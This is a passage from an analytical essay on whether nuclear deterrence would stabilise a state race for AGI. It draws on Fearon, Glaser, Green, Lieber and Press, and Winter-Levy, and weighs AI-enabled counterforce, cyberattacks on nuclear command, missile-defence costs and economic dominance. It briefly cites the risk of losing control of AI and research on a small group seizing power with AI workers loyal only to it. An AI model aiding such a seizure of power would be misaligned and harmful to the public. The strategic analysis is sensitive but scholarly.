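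Fearon thinks a lead would have some military value. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and the first country to use AGI well in battle might take territory that its nuclear-armed owner considered marginal. If China led, better targeting could help it disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that AGI would mostly favour defenders, because attackers must cross open ground. He also expects that turning a brilliant design into a working weapon would take time, since people must build factories, train units and settle disagreements about both.

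He argues that the nuclear revolution would be undone by a first strike that could reliably disarm a nuclear rival or by a nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack, but he considers both unlikely. He also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. If it could, no defence would work, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. Racing to get it first would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

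This is a fair complaint about unlimited hypotheticals, but some of the dangers that worry Hendrycks and colleagues are more specific, such as a cyberweapon that cripples a rival's infrastructure. Fearon would expect the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter such an attack. The two sides therefore disagree partly about AI and partly about whether a government would risk the destruction of its cities to punish an attack that had killed relatively few people at first.

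RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list five security problems that AGI might cause. Fearon concludes that two of them, sudden "wonder weapons" and a shift in the global balance of power, are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He is more concerned that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons. He also warns that if AI did weaken existing nuclear forces, the steps governments took to restore them could themselves be dangerous.

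Fearon's advice is for a state with well-protected nuclear forces. China would find it harder to follow if its leaders doubted that enough of their warheads, most of which they keep in storage, would survive an American attack.

His advice would calm an AI race only if secure second-strike forces prevent conquest, leaders believe this, and the belief stops them from fearing a rival's better technology. The Cold War is the longest test of all three claims.

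### Did second strikes prevent conquest?

No country has conquered a nuclear-armed state. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war with each other, and no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald, a contributor to Gavin's roundtable, calls this non-use the most important fact of the nuclear age. Some of the theory's critics accept that nuclear weapons have a calming effect. The political scientist Brendan Green, whose book *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) attacks the theory, expects that effect to be strongest when leaders are closest to using the weapons.

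The record doesn't settle the matter. The superpowers may have had little wish to conquer each other, and both remembered the Second World War. Nuclear weapons have also failed to prevent smaller attacks. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel was widely believed to have the bomb, but they were trying to recover land lost six years earlier. Waltz says Egypt attacked for political reasons without expecting a military victory. Ukraine seized part of Kursk, but that was also far short of trying to conquer Russia. The evidence fits Fearon's claim about conquest well, but it is less reassuring for a state worried about losing its outlying territory.

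### Did leaders trust their arsenals?

If leaders had fully accepted the theory of the nuclear revolution, they should have built enough weapons to retaliate and then stopped. Lieber and Press (2021), in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, call the theory arguably the dominant way of understanding nuclear weapons, but criticize it because the superpowers did not stop. They ask why states with such a powerful deterrent kept racing for better arms, building alliances and competing for strategic territory. Part of their answer is that leaders cannot be sure how much retaliation is enough to deter an enemy, or that a force that is safe today will stay safe. They expect governments to exploit any technology that might let them destroy a rival's arsenal, as governments have always done with military threats. But they concede that wealthy countries can keep their forces survivable if they accept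 the cost and effort.

*H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) discusses Green's findings from some 20,000 pages of American archival documents, mostly about the years from 1969 to 1979, when both superpowers already had large arsenals. American officials negotiated limits on the number of missiles because the Soviet Union was good at building many of them. Meanwhile, they improved the accuracy of American missiles and the United States' ability to find Soviet submarines, because the country was ahead in technology. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they made arms control harder to verify. In 1972 the National Security Council staff studied improvements to America's Minuteman missiles and found that a strike might leave only 35 of about 1,500 Soviet land-based intercontinental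 missiles.

Green thinks this competition was rational. Even if the United States could not disarm the Soviet Union, it could make Soviet leaders less sure they could retaliate. He argues that this could discourage them from starting crises, reassure American allies, and force Moscow to spend money protecting its weapons.

Glaser answers that, under the theory, governments should respond to a rival's build-up by protecting their ability to retaliate rather than ignore it. They can do this because retaliating is much easier than disarming an enemy. He estimates that each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, when a few hundred at most would have been enough to destroy the other's society. If 200 were enough, an attacker would have had to destroy more than 98 percent of the arsenal to be safe. He also finds it telling that American officials seldom asked how many Soviet warheads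 would survive a strike. Fiona Cunningham, another reviewer, notes that these officials never explained how a partial advantage would make Moscow back down in a crisis while it could still destroy several American cities.

Glaser gives more weight than Green does to the armed forces' influence. Presidents believed the Senate would not ratify an arms treaty without the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which gave officers a way to protect the weapons they wanted. Green replies that he found little sign of this in thousands of documents, and that civilian leaders repeatedly made the choices themselves. This is probably his strongest point, and Glaser agrees that steady civilian support for such weapons remains a puzzle. Other defenders think the critics have misdescribed the theory. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, says Green attacks a straw man. The review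 *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021) objects that Lieber and Press treat nuclear weapons too much like conventional ones, when only nuclear weapons could end civilization.

Jervis's own explanation was that officials still thought about nuclear weapons with ideas from before 1945. He also saw that the belief in superiority could sustain itself. Some American planners doubted that a larger arsenal had any military use, but wanted one because the Soviets might expect Americans to back down more readily if they believed they were behind. An AI lead could become valuable for the same reason. If Chinese leaders expected Washington to be bolder with better AI, American leaders might want the lead even if they doubted it would help in a war.

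The American documents suggest that officials only partly believed the theory. They mostly accepted that an all-out war would be a disaster, and they weren't seriously worried that the United States would lose its ability to retaliate, but they kept looking for an advantage.

China behaved much more as the theory expects. Cunningham wrote in 2021 that generations of Chinese leaders had kept a small force, planned only to retaliate, and made no attempt to match American or Soviet numbers. China had about 350 warheads then. It now has around 620 and is still building. One possible reason is that its leaders fear American advances could take away their ability to retaliate. Cunningham notes that building for this reason fits the theory better than building to gain an advantage.

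### Did leaders stop fearing a rival's better technology?

The Soviet Union is the closest precedent for a nuclear power losing an AI race. Its leaders thought they were falling behind in computers, and their large arsenal did not reassure them. Austin Long, an American nuclear policy adviser who contributed to Gavin's roundtable, quotes Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff: "Modern military power is based on technology, and technology is based on computers." Ogarkov noted that small children in America played with computers while some offices in his defence ministry had none. He thought his country could not catch up without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political one.

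Soviet officials feared that this lag would eventually cost them their ability to retaliate. In the 1980s an adviser to the defence ministry calculated that the land-based missile force could hit 80 targets after an American first strike. He expected that number to reach 150 by 2000, still short of the 200 he thought necessary. Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, worried that the United States might be preparing a surprise attack and had his intelligence services look for signs of one. An American review of this "war scare", declassified in 2015, judged that Soviet strategic forces were highly vulnerable to such an attack despite having more than 7,000 weapons.

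Some of this fear seems excessive. Losing 80 cities or bases would have been the worst disaster in American history, and there is no good evidence that Washington planned to risk it. Glaser reads Green's evidence as showing that the Soviet Union kept its ability to destroy the United States throughout the Cold War. But he concedes that Soviet missile submarines were easier to find than outside experts knew, that some Soviet uncertainty about the future was probably justified, and that the theory will need some qualification. Soviet leaders acted on their fear even if it was exaggerated.

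Soviet leaders responded to falling behind the United States mostly with military spending, which Long puts at 16 to 25 percent of the economy in the early 1980s, compared with at most 7 or 8 percent in the United States. They also looked for ways to retaliate that American technology could not block. Engineers built Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that, if Soviet leaders had switched it on, could allow a nuclear launch without further orders. Andropov considered underwater missiles that a space-based defence could not stop, an idea that eventually led to the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon. Mikhail Gorbachev then tried to reform the economy and the political system. None of them attacked the United States to stop it from pulling further ahead.

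The Cold War gives little support to the claim that nuclear weapons stop leaders from fearing technological inferiority, but the Soviet case is some evidence that leaders can tolerate that fear without starting a war. It is only one case, and Long thinks a more hawkish leader than Gorbachev might have made a different and disastrous choice. Soviet leaders also had years to adjust, and they could not have stopped the American computer industry by striking a few buildings. A government that expected a rival to make a decade of AI progress in a year, using a handful of large data centres, would have much less time and a more tempting target.

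The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 despite Gorbachev's reforms, with its nuclear forces intact and no foreign army on its soil. A secure arsenal would therefore do little to reassure a leader who feared losing power more than being invaded.

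## Could an AI lead take away a rival's ability to retaliate?

Soviet leaders feared that American computers would eventually take away their ability to retaliate. A government that falls behind in AI could have better reason for the same fear. Its nuclear arsenal makes falling behind tolerable only while enough missiles can survive an attack and reach their targets. A rival that could prevent retaliation could threaten the country's cities without risking its own.

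A state with an AI lead could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, cut them off from the leaders who order their use, or shoot the missiles down. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined all three routes in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and again in March 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, but they are much less sure it would if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months.

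### Finding and destroying the weapons

To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces at once. Suppose the rival has 100 targets, counting submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. At 99.9 percent for each target, the chance rises to 90 percent. Real chances would not be independent, because a decoy that fooled the attacker's software once might fool it everywhere. One survivor could be enough to retaliate. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

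Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. AI could help by combining faint signals that human analysts would miss, such as sounds, magnetic disturbances and wakes on the surface. Underwater drones might then follow a submarine that other sensors had found. But a navy would need an enormous number of drones, and it would have to put some of its sensors in waters where the defender could destroy them. The defender could also mislead the sensors by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that worried governments could even put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake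 Qinghai.

AI looks more useful for finding mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software could search them for launchers. In most unclassified studies, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area would also reduce the number of warheads needed. The owner can respond without good AI by stretching nets over roads, building dummy launchers and driving faster.

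Silos don't move, and attackers know where they are. They used to be safe because missiles were inaccurate. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 brief by Lieber and Press, estimates that an American submarine warhead had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. At 90 percent, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 missiles, and firing three at each would leave fewer than one on average. A government that trusts its warning systems could still launch its missiles before the warheads landed, if its leaders decided within minutes.

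Lieber and Press make the best case that this danger is real and older than modern AI. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argues that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals, and notes that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. ("Counterforce" means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons.) In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press recall modelling an American first strike on Russia in 2006, using the kind of calculation that Cold War analysts had used to show that such an attack would fail. They found that it could now destroy the Russian arsenal. Such a model shows what might happen if the attacker has accurate information, which the other side would work hardest to prevent.

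Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks that no amount of computing will give an attacker the complete picture it needs. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains the two main arguments of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). The first is that some of the data will be false. An analyst needs a theory about which reports to ignore, and more reports of uncertain quality cannot supply one. The second, from computer science, is that each new piece of data has to be reconciled with all the others, and this work can grow faster than anyone can add computers. The calculation could then take years, which is too long for attacking a truck that moves every few hours.

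Lin points out that the second argument is about the worst case. Many real situations may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. This is a serious gap in Geist's argument if he means to show that a disarming strike is impossible. But the defender can try to create the difficult cases, and Lin thinks it has an advantage there. It can test decoys against its own launchers and submarines, whose weaknesses it knows better than any enemy. AI might help the defender most of all. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), a review of the same book, describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine faked media, false signals and radar deception. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine.

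Fearon adds that even a very intelligent machine can't predict some things. If a general privately flips a coin to choose a plan, an enemy's AI can't predict the choice, and a launcher's route could be chosen the same way. He also doubts that anyone could reliably estimate the chance that an attack would succeed, because it would involve thousands of steps and nobody could rehearse it on the real target. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's weapons are. The president would have to decide whether to believe the claim, and could check it only by starting a nuclear war.

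An attacker might settle for destroying most of a rival's weapons, and Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over whether that would be worth anything. Most academics think that a country hit by a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would not have won in any useful sense. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, an AI lead could matter long before it made a perfect strike possible, because it would reduce *W*, the harm the leading country expects from nuclear war. In the earlier strike calculation, with a 15 percent added chance of nuclear war, a leader had to put the harm of losing the race at 57 or more to justify a strike. If AI cut *W* from 100 to 50, that threshold would fall to about 32.

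### Disabling command systems

A state might keep its weapons but lose the ability to order their use. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in American nuclear command, and the Modern War Institute counts more than 250. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit, so using AI to locate them would help an attacker little. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and thinks it might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to hunt down the remaining launchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also treats AI as a possible new threat to command systems, although AI could improve their defences too.

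Governments can reduce the danger by disconnecting these systems from other networks. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, stress that the weapons are primitive. The first bombs contained no computers, and an enemy cannot directly hack a warhead that isn't on a network. Launch orders are more exposed because they must reach submarines and missile trucks by radio. Fearon thinks strong encryption and code tables printed on paper could protect them. He has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash the officers, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five worst problems.

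An attacker would again be unable to test its plan. It could try its software on a model of the enemy's network, but the model would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. If the enemy found the software in the real network, it might conclude that an attack was coming.

Silencing a rival's government might also trigger the response the attacker was trying to prevent. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has its semi-automatic launch system, Perimetr. Fearon adds that a broken command system can be repaired, so the attacker would have to follow up quickly with bombs or overthrow the government.

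### Missile defence and the cost of interceptors

If a missile were launched between the United States and Russia or China, the defender would have less than 30 minutes to detect it, predict its path and hit it with an interceptor missile. The attacker can confuse the defender with cheap decoys. AI could help tell decoys from warheads, but it would need good data on enemy missile tests, and the enemy could falsify those tests. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

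The best argument for missile defence is that AI could change these prices. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), predicted that robot factories might make thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument that doesn't depend on robots, asking how much a defender must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on missiles.

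In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender loses any spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while missiles stayed at $1 million, the defender would win easily. But that would take a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale predicts only that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

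The table reworks his example with some assumptions about how many interceptors each missile would require. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Case | Price of an interceptor | Interceptors per missile | Defender's cost for each $1 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale's starting point | $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
| Ten times cheaper | $1 million | 1 | $1 million |
| A hundred times cheaper | $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
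| A hundred times cheaper, with two shots at one warhead and at each of nine decoys | $100,000 | 20 | $2 million |
| A hundred times cheaper, but in orbit, with one in 50 close enough to help | $100,000 | 50 | $5 million |

Decoys and orbital motion can therefore cancel out even a hundredfold saving. The last row matters because Pimpale suggests putting tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. They would keep moving, so most would be over the wrong part of the world when a missile took off.

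Pimpale's evidence for cheaper hardware comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration made up about half of one company's spending and more than two-thirds of the other's. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale expects some of this because factories employ many engineers, and design and testing often make parts expensive. A satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Defence contractors also spend heavily on paperwork and on staff with security clearances. The mechanism is plausible, but his figures support a much smaller reduction than a hundredfold.

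He also assumes that the rival's missiles do not get cheaper. That would be true only if the rival had no useful AI of its own. A country one year behind could still use last year's models to design decoys.

Pimpale's argument is stronger when he combines a first strike with a shield. If the strike destroyed 95 percent of a rival's 600 warheads and the shield stopped 90 percent of the rest, three would get through, even though neither worked perfectly. A leader who would accept no losses still wouldn't attack, but one who believed in damage limitation might.

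A shield against missiles would also not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the enemy's country or release them from underwater drones near its ports. To be safe, a government would need AI that could find those weapons too.

### How quickly each side could move

An AI lead is most dangerous when it produces new military capabilities faster than the other side can respond. Winter-Levy calls the resulting gaps windows of vulnerability. Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's Columbia-class submarines. Shipbuilders started the first in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. OpenAI has published a thought experiment in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by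 2030. Ten years at that pace would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040. The last of these submarines might not yet have gone on its first patrol by then, but undersea sensing would already be about 50 years ahead of what planners would have expected by the time the submarine retired.

A country that knows how to build a sensor must still produce and deploy enough of them to cover an ocean. The leader in AI would have to launch satellites, mass-produce drones and train crews, and its rival would see much of this. The rival's cheapest responses are quicker. For example, China built about 350 missile silos in roughly four years, without needing the world's best AI.

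Outsiders might not notice, however, if a state improved only the software that analyzes its existing satellite pictures. Of the three routes, a sudden gain against mobile launchers is therefore the most likely to come as a surprise. A missile shield is the least likely, since its owner would have to build it in full view.

Pimpale argues that the lagging side would eventually lose a building contest if each new silo cost more to build than to defeat. It could seek a treaty limiting the leader's forces, but the leader would have little reason to sign. It could also sabotage the leader's AI, and Pimpale thinks it would have to do so before the lead became too large. This gives the lagging side another motive for a preventive attack, though that motive depends on a forecast about weapons that nobody has built.

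### Why a doubtful threat is still dangerous

Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a first strike simply because AI has improved the odds. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. This could happen even if the AI doesn't work, as long as officials suspect that it might.

A government that doubts its deterrent can disperse its launchers, hand launch authority to lower-ranking officers, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. These steps make it harder to disarm but also make accidents more likely. Launchers that drive faster crash more often, as Winter-Levy points out, and crews who avoid the radio are harder to call back. An enemy watching trucks leave their bases during a crisis cannot easily tell whether they are hiding or preparing to fire.

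Goldstein and Salib imagine more extreme measures. If AI-guided drones could assassinate a president, the United States might want more than one person to have the power to launch. Other states might build "dead hand" systems that fire unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. A weak state might threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could stop.

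Shorter decision times leave less chance to catch a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would not begin with so few and reported a false alarm. He was right; sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. A system that launched automatically on such a warning would not have given an officer the chance to make that judgment.

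A frightened government may also give more of these decisions to machines. Horowitz (2026) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that the more confident nuclear states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence is still early. If the argument is right, an American lead in AI could make Russia or China automate sooner and more carelessly, even if that lead never threatened their submarines.

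The Modern War Institute notes that uncertainty can also discourage a first strike. If both sides flood each other's sensors with fakes, a general can't be sure that a strike would work and may be less tempted to try. That is reassuring in peacetime, but in a crisis the same fakes could make it harder for a government to tell that its enemy is not attacking.

### Differences between the arsenals

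The United States has more than half of its deployed warheads on submarines, which can sail directly into the open Atlantic and Pacific. It has no mobile launchers on land, and the locations of its silos have been known for decades. Its ability to retaliate would therefore be most vulnerable to a breakthrough in finding submarines. Britain would be even more vulnerable, because its only nuclear weapons are submarine-launched.

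Russia has far more warheads than China and spreads them more widely, over silos, trucks, submarines and bombers. Its submarines can stay near home, where its own forces can protect them. It is also developing nuclear-powered cruise missiles, underwater drones and other weapons to get around missile defences (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). Lieber and Press's 2006 model suggests that Russia might still be vulnerable to a well-informed surprise attack. But even a strike that destroyed 95 percent of its 4,400 stockpiled warheads would leave 220.

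China is the most exposed of the three because it keeps most of its warheads in storage. A surprise attack in peacetime could hit many launchers before crews had fitted warheads to them, although some stored warheads might survive underground for later use. China has only a few missile submarines, and they are noisier than American ones. It also has far less computing power than the United States, so it would lag in Pimpale's spending contest. Lieber and Press expected technology to widen this gap, with weaker nuclear states struggling to protect their forces while the strongest remained secure.

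China has already begun to close the gap. Even if some of its new silos are empty, an attacker that cannot tell which ones must aim at them all. Aiming two warheads at each of 350 silos would use 700 of the roughly 1,770 that the United States has deployed. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China to have around 1,500 warheads by 2035, about when Pimpale thinks AI could make a disarming strike practical. Seven or eight of those 1,500 would get through the strike and shield imagined earlier, compared with about three of today's arsenal. The assumption that a lagging state's missiles and decoys stay expensive also fits China poorly, because China is unusually good at cheap manufacturing.

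The expansion makes a disarming strike harder, but it also makes a false alarm like the one in 1983 more dangerous. Chinese leaders have little they could launch at once while most warheads are in storage, and the danger grows as crews put more warheads on missiles and the early-warning system develops.

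## Do nuclear weapons protect against economic, political and cyber dominance?

Suppose China's new silos would protect enough of its missiles for it to retaliate after any American attack. The United States could not then conquer China, however good American AI became. But China's leaders could still lose export markets, control over what their citizens read, minor territorial disputes, or the loyalty of their own officials. If they expected such losses to end their rule, the harm from losing the race, *L*, would stay high even with a secure arsenal.

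### Five ways an AI lead could shift power

CNAS identifies five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and downstream political effects. In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes expects that some attempts to turn AGI into power could fail, because AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks and cost less than the alternatives.

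Forecasts of the economic effect vary widely. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that the leaders' economies would far outgrow the others within a decade. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 percent a year and the other by 5 percent, the first will be more than eight times larger after ten years. RAND researchers use the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early AGI lead that reinforces itself and becomes lasting.

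*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, calls such forecasts an illusion. Manufacturing and professions like law and banking make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20 percent, or less than 2 percent a year over ten years. The calculation leaves out care work and construction because the writer expects AI to do little there, whereas Aschenbrenner expects robots to do that work too. Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) compares AI that assists workers with AI that works by itself. Giving up the second kind until 2045 would make sense only if it brought other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. That is a large loss, but a country could bear it over two decades.

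The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from Kenneth Pomeranz's history of how Europe pulled ahead of China during industrialisation. Britain then used steamships to force China to open its ports. Nuclear weapons would let China stop a foreign navy from forcing its ports open again, but they would not make other countries buy Chinese goods.

The information mechanism depends on people getting their news and answers from AI models. According to the Jamestown Foundation, tests have found that leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan, or repeat the official line, and that some distort information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Beijing would see the opposite problem in Chinese people using an American model, but it can block foreign services. A country's models can also be popular without being the best.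 The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, another opinion piece, reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, thinks it fanciful that AI could quickly persuade most of a population to adopt its owner's view, and expects more distrust and division instead.

If a rival gains a military lead, a nuclear state could lose influence as well as the marginal territory that Fearon mentions. Armenia was Russia's treaty ally, but in 2020 Azerbaijan used its drones to win back much of the land that Armenian forces held in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan took the rest in a day in September 2023, while about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers were there. Azerbaijani fire killed several of them, and Moscow accepted an apology. Russia's treaty did not cover Karabakh and its army was busy in Ukraine, so nuclear weapons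 had little to do with the outcome, but they also did not prevent Russia from losing influence.

The political effects could hurt the country in the lead as much as the one behind. CNAS wants Washington to build programmes that cushion AGI's effects on society at home and abroad, so that societies do not break down. Fearon cites research on how a small group could seize power using AI workers loyal only to itself, a danger that comes from succeeding in AI.

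### Losses that arrive in slices

Schelling wrote that a child must have invented salami tactics. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. The term is usually traced to Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communists in the late 1940s and boasted of removing the other parties slice by slice. Hungary's multiparty system ended without a new invasion, though Soviet troops were already in the country.

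The earlier strike calculation can show why this works. Suppose a state will lose 60 points in total, in slices of 3, on a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 100. It could end the process with a nuclear threat that carries a 5 percent risk of war, an expected loss of 5 points. That is clearly better than losing 60. But its leaders can also wait for one more slice, hoping that the problem goes away and they never have to run the risk. Waiting loses 3 points and might avoid the expected loss of 5, so it makes sense if the chance of the problem going away is above 60 percent. If each slice is only half a point, the chance only has to be above 10 percent.

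A government that is behind in AI can usually hope that its next model will help it catch up. The Cipher Brief article estimates the American lead at only two or three months and argues that AI has no single threshold that brings decisive advantage. Experts and members of Congress at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) likewise concluded that the risks would grow as systems improved, without depending on one milestone. If progress became as fast as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, however, each advance would be larger and a government that was behind would lose hope sooner.

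Secure arsenals may even encourage small attacks, according to the stability-instability paradox. The idea goes back to *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965) by Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist. Snyder also gave the opposite argument, that fear of gradual escalation might deter small attacks too.

The 1999 fighting at Kargil supports both ideas. A year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent soldiers across the line that divides Kashmir. India fought to recover the ground but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. Snyder was writing about armed force, but the paradox seems to apply even more strongly to a rival that doesn't use force, since few leaders expect a trade dispute to become a nuclear war.

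It can also be hard to establish who is responsible for a cyberattack. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate, including to large companies in the United States, Britain and France. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military eight months later, and the United States imposed sanctions and eventually charged six Russian officers. All three countries had nuclear weapons, but none treated the attack as a reason to threaten Russia with war.

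A cyberattack that blacked out a whole country for weeks would be different, because it would be a single event with many deaths and probably an obvious suspect. Nuclear threats therefore offer more protection against the crippling cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues describe than against constant theft and disruption. A government could not close this gap by publishing a list of the attacks it would punish, because the list would also show rivals which attacks it would tolerate. France keeps its vital interests vague for the same reason. Stokes seems to count on this gap when he considers how Washington might stop China from getting AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as writing that cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

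### Where does "important enough" begin?

Fearon answers with his auction, in which even a state that is weaker in every other way can bid by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, slicing works only until the victim decides that the next slice is too much, and an attacker that cannot tell when that will happen has a reason to be careful with every slice.

Nuclear weapons protect best against demands. A rival that wants a port or a change of government has to ask for it, and the target can refuse and leave the rival to decide whether to escalate. A company that takes export markets from a country's firms demands nothing from that country's government. To use a nuclear threat, the government would have to make the demand itself, by telling foreigners to stop selling or lift their sanctions. Schelling called this compellence and thought it usually harder than deterrence, partly because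 the other side has to be seen to give way. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others.

Some governments have used nuclear threats to resist economic pressure. On 27 February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine, President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert and gave Western sanctions as one of his reasons. Western governments kept adding sanctions. In September 2017 the UN Security Council limited oil sales to North Korea, and within days a North Korean state body threatened to sink Japan with a nuclear bomb and reduce the United States to ashes. The council tightened the limits that December. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1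 percent in 2018.

Pakistan is a harder case for sceptics of nuclear threats, because General Kidwai had listed economic strangulation among its possible reasons for using nuclear weapons. In April 2025 India suspended the treaty that shares the rivers of the Indus basin, on which most Pakistani farming depends. Pakistan's government said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war. The ceasefire in May left the suspension in place, and Pakistan did not resume fighting to end it. But India lacked the dams to hold back much of the water, so the threat may still be deterring India from cutting off the supply, which is what Pakistan fears most.

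None of these governments gave up what it cared about most. Russia went on fighting in Ukraine, and North Korea kept its missiles. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks against nuclear states had an extremely mixed record, and thought even that description was generous.

It is hard to know how much nuclear weapons contributed to this resistance. Saddam Hussein had none and survived twelve years of severe sanctions, then lost power within weeks when the Americans invaded. Cuba's Communist government lasted through six decades of American embargo. Sanctions rarely topple governments, so their failure in Moscow and Pyongyang is only weak evidence for Fearon's view. His argument that nuclear weapons protect against invasion is much stronger.

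These cases suggest that the stakes become "important enough" when an identifiable rival tries to take something whose loss would quickly ruin the leaders or the country. Even severe economic pain has not been enough so far. Winter-Levy suggests that leaders may be similarly cautious about losing a race for AGI, because they know what nuclear war looks like but are very unsure how bad it would be to live in a world where another state had won. Sanctions may be a poor guide to the pressure an AI leader could apply. Russia could sell its oil to China and India, but a country with a much larger economy and the best technology might be able to give nearly every alternative buyer a reason to refuse.

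### Keeping a country and keeping a regime

The Soviet Union had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads in 1991. That August, hardliners trying to save the union detained Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including his link to nuclear command. One of them was the defence minister, who had his own nuclear briefcase, so for three days the plotters probably controlled the world's largest arsenal. But they needed soldiers to storm the Russian parliament building, and key commanders would not do it. In December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the union dissolved.

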